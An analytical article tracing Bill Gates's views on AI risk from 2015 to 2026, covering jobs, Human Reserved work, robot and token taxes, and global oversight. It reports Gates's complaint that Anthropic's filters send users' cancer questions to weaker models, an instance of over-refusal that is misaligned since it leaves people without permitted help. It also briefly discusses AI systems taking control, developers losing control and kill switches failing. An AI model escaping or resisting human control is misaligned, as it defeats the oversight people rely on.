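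Gates also mentioned the chance of "the system taking control". He said he was less concerned about this "for some reasons", which he didn't give, and was glad other people were concerned. Altman didn't ask about his reasons or comment on the risk. Neither man discussed how to make an AI system do what its operators intend, although the episode had promised to show Altman's commitment to safety. Gates never asked how OpenAI tested its models or what would make it hold one back. By September 2026, Altman was telling the UN Security Council that the two main dangers were losing control of the future to AI and too few people holding power over it, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

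Gates worried about human purpose, a problem that "befuddles" him. He enjoys working on malaria and thinks he is good at it, and he asked what he would do if a machine told him to go and play pickleball because it could eradicate malaria faster. He thought there was, for the first time, a real chance of this happening within 20 years. He wondered whether people who grew up with no shortage of teachers, doctors and good ideas would find an answer that he could not.

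Altman said this was the hardest part for him too, since OpenAI "might be the last hard thing I ever do". He was confident that people would never run out of problems or of ways to do things for each other. He suggested they might be deciding which galaxy they liked instead of solving malaria. But he did not think they could choose to avoid the change. "This is now an unstoppable technological course," he said. "The value is too great."

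That is hard to reconcile with the inspections he had proposed earlier, which would be pointless if nobody could stop a model that failed them. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2026 statement to the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. The technology may still be as unstoppable as he said, since one company's pause does not stop an industry. But the only reason Altman gave in the interview was the technology's value, and governments have sometimes restricted technologies despite their value. Gates did not challenge the claim and went on to ask whether AI might help people go to war less.

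## Gates's own view of AI risk, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, more than eight years before he interviewed Altman, Gates said while answering questions on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if society managed it well. He expected the danger to come a few decades later. He agreed with Elon Musk about this and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

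For about ten years Gates kept roughly to the view that helpful machines would come first and dangerous ones much later. By August 2026 he had abandoned it.

### Real but manageable

In his March 2023 essay, Gates asked whether a machine might decide that humans were a threat, or stop caring about them. He answered "Possibly," but thought the problem was "no more urgent today" than before the latest advances. He also warned about people who would use AI to do harm.

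That month Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Gates opposed the pause, although he said he was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands, as Bove (2023) reported in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*. He argued that a pause would hold back only the people who agreed to it. "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI," he told ABC News in a 2023 interview quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

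On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates and Altman both signed it. The statement did not recommend any policy, so Gates could sign it while opposing a pause.

Six weeks later he sounded much calmer. In a Gates Notes post, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he wrote that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think" or as rosy as others think. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, but he had only set aside the question of a "super AI" with its own goals to write about nearer problems, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks, bias and lost jobs.

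He based his optimism about those problems on how people had handled earlier technologies. After the first car crashes, people brought in speed limits, licences and safety standards rather than banning cars. He expected AI to matter as much as the PC, which had changed office work without ending it, but to be less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution. He also suggested that governments consider a global body for AI like the IAEA, so his doubts about Altman's version a few months later are a little surprising.

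Gates stayed hopeful about jobs into 2024. Royle reported that he had dismissed fears of mass unemployment and imagined people working three days a week while "machines can make all the food". By February 2025 he was less sure that giving people more power was always good. Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't always get pushed in the right direction". The technology site TechSpot reported that he also listed losing control of advanced AI among the "very scary" threats facing young people.

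In his January 2026 letter, Gates put the misuse of AI first and its effect on jobs second. He wrote that a non-government group using "open source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon" was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anyone can download and alter open-source models. According to Fortune, he expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years and wanted society to spend 2026 preparing. He left the choice of policies to others.

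### What changed his mind

Seven months later, Gates (2026) proposed policies of his own in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words that Gates Notes published on 26 August under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here". He wrote that the world needed a plan "to ensure that the good outweighs the bad". Fried (2026) reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that Gates had told Axios there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" if the world stayed on its present course. The newsletter Tech Brew noted that he thought he might now be the "shrillest voice" on the subject.

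This was partly because AI had improved much faster than he expected. Gates told The New York Times that technology had truly stunned him three times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the interview, *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). The first two were the graphical user interface and OpenAI's demonstration at his house. The third came in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he thought such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

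The other reason was how the industry had behaved. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, that people in AI had for years named points at which they would stop and think. These included models making it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, people becoming emotionally dependent on machines, large job losses, and developers losing control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, adding that almost nobody was saying so.

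By late September he was more definite about two of them, telling Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the cyber and biological thresholds early in the year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). For cyberattacks, he pointed to models that find security bugs in code that humans had checked for more than 20 years. For biology, he said small groups could now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before. Other programmers can check the bugs, but the biological claim is much harder to test because the most direct proof would be to make the pathogen.

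Gates had also thought that loss of control was many years away, but he now said on GeekWire's podcast, "We're seeing lack of control." He cited Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. Gates had told Altman to expect that understanding to grow.

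### Why the PC is no longer a guide

Gates now thought people underestimated AI partly because they compared it with earlier technologies, a comparison that had reassured him in 2023. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of the essay, he wrote that American workers took several generations to move from farms to offices, and that the new jobs still needed human thought. AI can do the thinking itself, so workers who lose one job to it may find that it can do the next one too. He dismissed the objection that models make mistakes, because developers were quickly fixing those errors. One of his examples was Sudoku, which he had told Khan the models couldn't solve.

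He still uses part of the old comparison. He told Klein that AI should have to meet safety rules, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and he had used cars to make much the same point in 2023. But he no longer assumes that society will have time to adapt.

Gates expects "far fewer" jobs unless governments intervene. Sales, customer support, paralegal work and software engineering may be among the first affected, followed by tasks such as assessing loan applications and deciding which patients to treat first. He thinks robots will start to compete for some construction and hospitality work by 2030. Competition would speed this up, because once one company uses the savings from automation to cut prices, its rivals have to follow. HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* (2026) quotes him calling this "a vicious cycle". He compared the possible damage to the Great Depression,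 when unemployment reached about 25%. He wrote that AI may not push unemployment that high, but that the lost jobs would not return when the economy recovered.

So far the damage is much smaller. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, agrees with Gates that young workers are suffering first. Etzioni (2026) cited figures from Stanford in his GeekWire column, *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*. Employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. But the Stanford researchers saw no widespread displacement, and American unemployment was 4.1% in July. HRD reported that employers had cited AI in more than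 87,700 announced layoffs since January, though they may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that business is bad. Gates told Klein that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed.

His forecast therefore depends mainly on the argument that AI can replace thinking in general. When Gates first called for a robot tax, Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) replied with *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*. Bessen, an economist, is known for pointing out that American banks employed more tellers in the decades after cash machines arrived. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches. But cash machines did only part of a teller's job. If AI can also do the rest, opening more branches will not create more jobs for tellers.

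### Attackers and companions

Gates told Altman that good people with equally powerful systems could keep a "bad guy" in check, but he now thinks cyberattackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can repair weaknesses. A model that finds a flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it. Gates has also warned that autonomous weapons would let governments kill without a human taking part in the decision, and that AI would make it cheaper to monitor and manipulate public opinion.

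He also worries about children growing up with AI companions, which are always available, never get angry and never push a child to deal with someone different. Gates found it hard to make friends as a boy, and he doubts that he would have worked on his social skills if he had had an AI companion. He supported this with Jonathan Haidt's argument about social media in *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt's argument makes the danger plausible, but studies of children who use AI companions would be better evidence.

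### New institutions

Gates wants new national bodies that can set priorities across security, employment, education, taxation and health, because no existing agency was designed for a technology that affects all these areas. To design them, he would start by having national leaders regularly bring together economists, technologists, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions are failing. His proposal leaves open what powers these bodies would have and whether they could overrule existing departments.

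Etzioni would rather use the regulators that America already has. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI in diagnosis, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud, and banking regulators can stop a bank from refusing a mortgage solely on a model's output. He also noted that Gates warns the world cannot afford to move slowly, yet wants institutions that will take years to build. Existing regulators are well suited to the cases Etzioni chose, which all concern a particular use of AI in an industry that already has a regulator. They are less suited to a general model that could help someone design a pathogen, because such a model may never come before any of those agencies.

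Gates proposes a global organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, as Altman's plan did, and from aviation rules and the ozone treaties. Countries agree on common aviation safety standards and can refuse entry to airlines from countries that don't meet them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined the treaty.

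The aviation and ozone models improve on the plan Altman described to Gates because they put countries that refuse to take part at a disadvantage. Gates also wants the countries that control critical parts of the AI supply chain to begin meeting now, and those countries could in principle deny chips to one that refused. But he has not said what inspectors would look for or what they could forbid. Etzioni accepts that such a body may work in the long term, but he fears a bureaucracy like the UN's.

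### Human Reserved

Gates proposes to "set aside certain things for only people to do", as The National (2026) quoted him. He calls this Human Reserved and compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads and houses but choose not to. For example, he wrote that a robot shouldn't tell a patient that they have an incurable disease, even though there is "no technical reason why it couldn't".

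Some work would stay human permanently. In comments to Axios, Gates suggested childcare and jury service as examples. Other jobs would get temporary protection because the people doing them, such as a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction, could not realistically change careers. Governments could also phase AI into an occupation over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would remain in charge but use AI to do more.

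Gates tried to work out how much employment this could save, partly by discussing it with Claude. He said in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) that he could imagine reserving at most 40% of jobs at first, "in a very extreme form of it". GeekWire reported that his ideas for reaching 40% included shorter working days and earlier retirement, which would spread the remaining work among more people.

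He acknowledged that he didn't know who should choose the jobs, by what criteria, or how to stop companies from cheating. Axios also asked how a country would protect workers if foreign competitors automated. Foreign competition matters less for jurors and childminders, whose work has to be done locally, than for the older manufacturing workers Gates wants to protect temporarily. Their employer could obey the rule and still lose its customers to a cheaper factory abroad.

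Etzioni called Human Reserved Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one". He supports reserving work for people when human presence itself matters, but not protecting jobs because the workers have nowhere else to go, which would make services more expensive. He also pointed out that there are too few carers to do the work that would be reserved for them. Home health and personal care aides in America earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the government projects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. If only people may provide care, he argued, it will go to the families who can pay the most.

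Etzioni would raise carers' pay and use machines in the hours nobody covers. He disclosed that he sits on the board of ElliQ, which makes an AI companion for older people, so he has an interest in that answer. His proposal is fairly close to the mix of people and machines that Gates suggests for education and mental health care.

### Taxing tokens and robots

Gates also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI companies bill for. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot immediately. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A tax would slow the replacement of workers a little and help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

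Employers can deduct wages too, so the deduction alone does not favour the robot, but the payroll tax does. On a salary of $50,000, the employer's share is 7.65%, or $3,825 a year, and the employer pays no comparable tax on a robot. Counting other taxes as well, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that America taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%.

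Etzioni said he would sign the robot tax tomorrow. Economic theory offers some support for at least a temporary one. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that a tax makes sense while workers who can no longer change occupation are still working, and that it should fall to zero once they retire. This supports a tax to help people like Gates's 55-year-old construction worker more than it supports a permanent tax. Gates concedes that the tax is inefficient but says that a society made richer by AI can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people in work.

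The token tax has more serious problems. Etzioni compared it to taxing keystrokes, because it is based on how much a model writes rather than how many people the model replaces. A class learning calculus from an AI tutor uses tokens constantly, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few. Gates wants to spare beneficial uses such as education and medicine, but the tax authority would then have to know what each customer was using the model for.

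Falling token prices are another difficulty. Etzioni cited a Stanford estimate that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024. A 10% tax would have raised $2 at the first price and less than a cent at the second. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would have risen from 5% of the price to about 14 times the price. The percentage tax could still raise a lot if people bought enough extra tokens. But users could avoid either tax by running models on their own laptops or on foreign servers, and Etzioni expects a tax to make Chinese models more attractive.

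TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* noted that Gates gave no detailed rate or funding mechanism. He told Axios that the change was greater than any tax reform in his lifetime, at a time when politics was more polarised than he had ever known it.

### Washington, the industry and slowing down

Gates no longer rejects a slowdown in principle. He wrote that if someone had a credible plan to slow AI down globally, "I would likely support it". He does not expect such a plan because the economic and geopolitical pressures are too strong. In 2023 he objected that a pause would bind only the good guys, and he still thinks a partial pause is unlikely to work. People in the industry tell him they might slow down if everyone else did.

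He wants governments to break this deadlock, starting with models that can design new molecules. He would make monitoring mandatory for these models, whether free or commercial, and require it to stay in place when someone copies them. He told Klein that open-source models could remain free and customisable but should run only on platforms where governments can check the safeguards. That would be hard to enforce, since someone who has downloaded a model can run it on a private computer. Filters also block legitimate work. Gates complained that Anthropic had made them too strict on its Mythos and Fable models, which send users' questions about cancer to weaker models.

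The Trump administration prefers voluntary testing. Under an executive order the president signed in June, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, but it may not turn the programme into a licensing system. Gates asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen if a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he told GeekWire.

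CTV News predicted that Gates's essay would meet significant pushback from the administration and many in Silicon Valley, who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. In September, Klein told Gates that President Trump, the presidential adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought product liability and companies' own interests were enough to keep AI safe. Gates called relying on self-regulation "just insane". Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people. In CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026), Gates said most of society did not realise how quickly AI was moving.

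Gates also says the industry's leaders privately share his fears but keep quiet while trying to raise trillions of dollars. "I know they're all worried," he told GeekWire, though he limited the claim to the leaders he knows, "which is basically everybody but Elon". In 2015 he had named Musk as the person who shared his concern. Outsiders can't check what executives tell Gates in private, but some, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given similar warnings in public.

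Gates argued in September that a kill switch would not be enough either, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'A billion deaths'*. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not a copy that a terrorist has downloaded. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates has since urged lawmakers to make AI their top priority.

On 3 December 2026, Gates told an Axios conference in San Francisco that some of the industry's early safeguards had been "foolish in a sense", according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* (2026). They were based on the assumption that one company, such as OpenAI, would have the powerful system and could decide not to release it. Several companies in the United States and China are now building such systems, so one company's restraint would not prevent others from having the technology.
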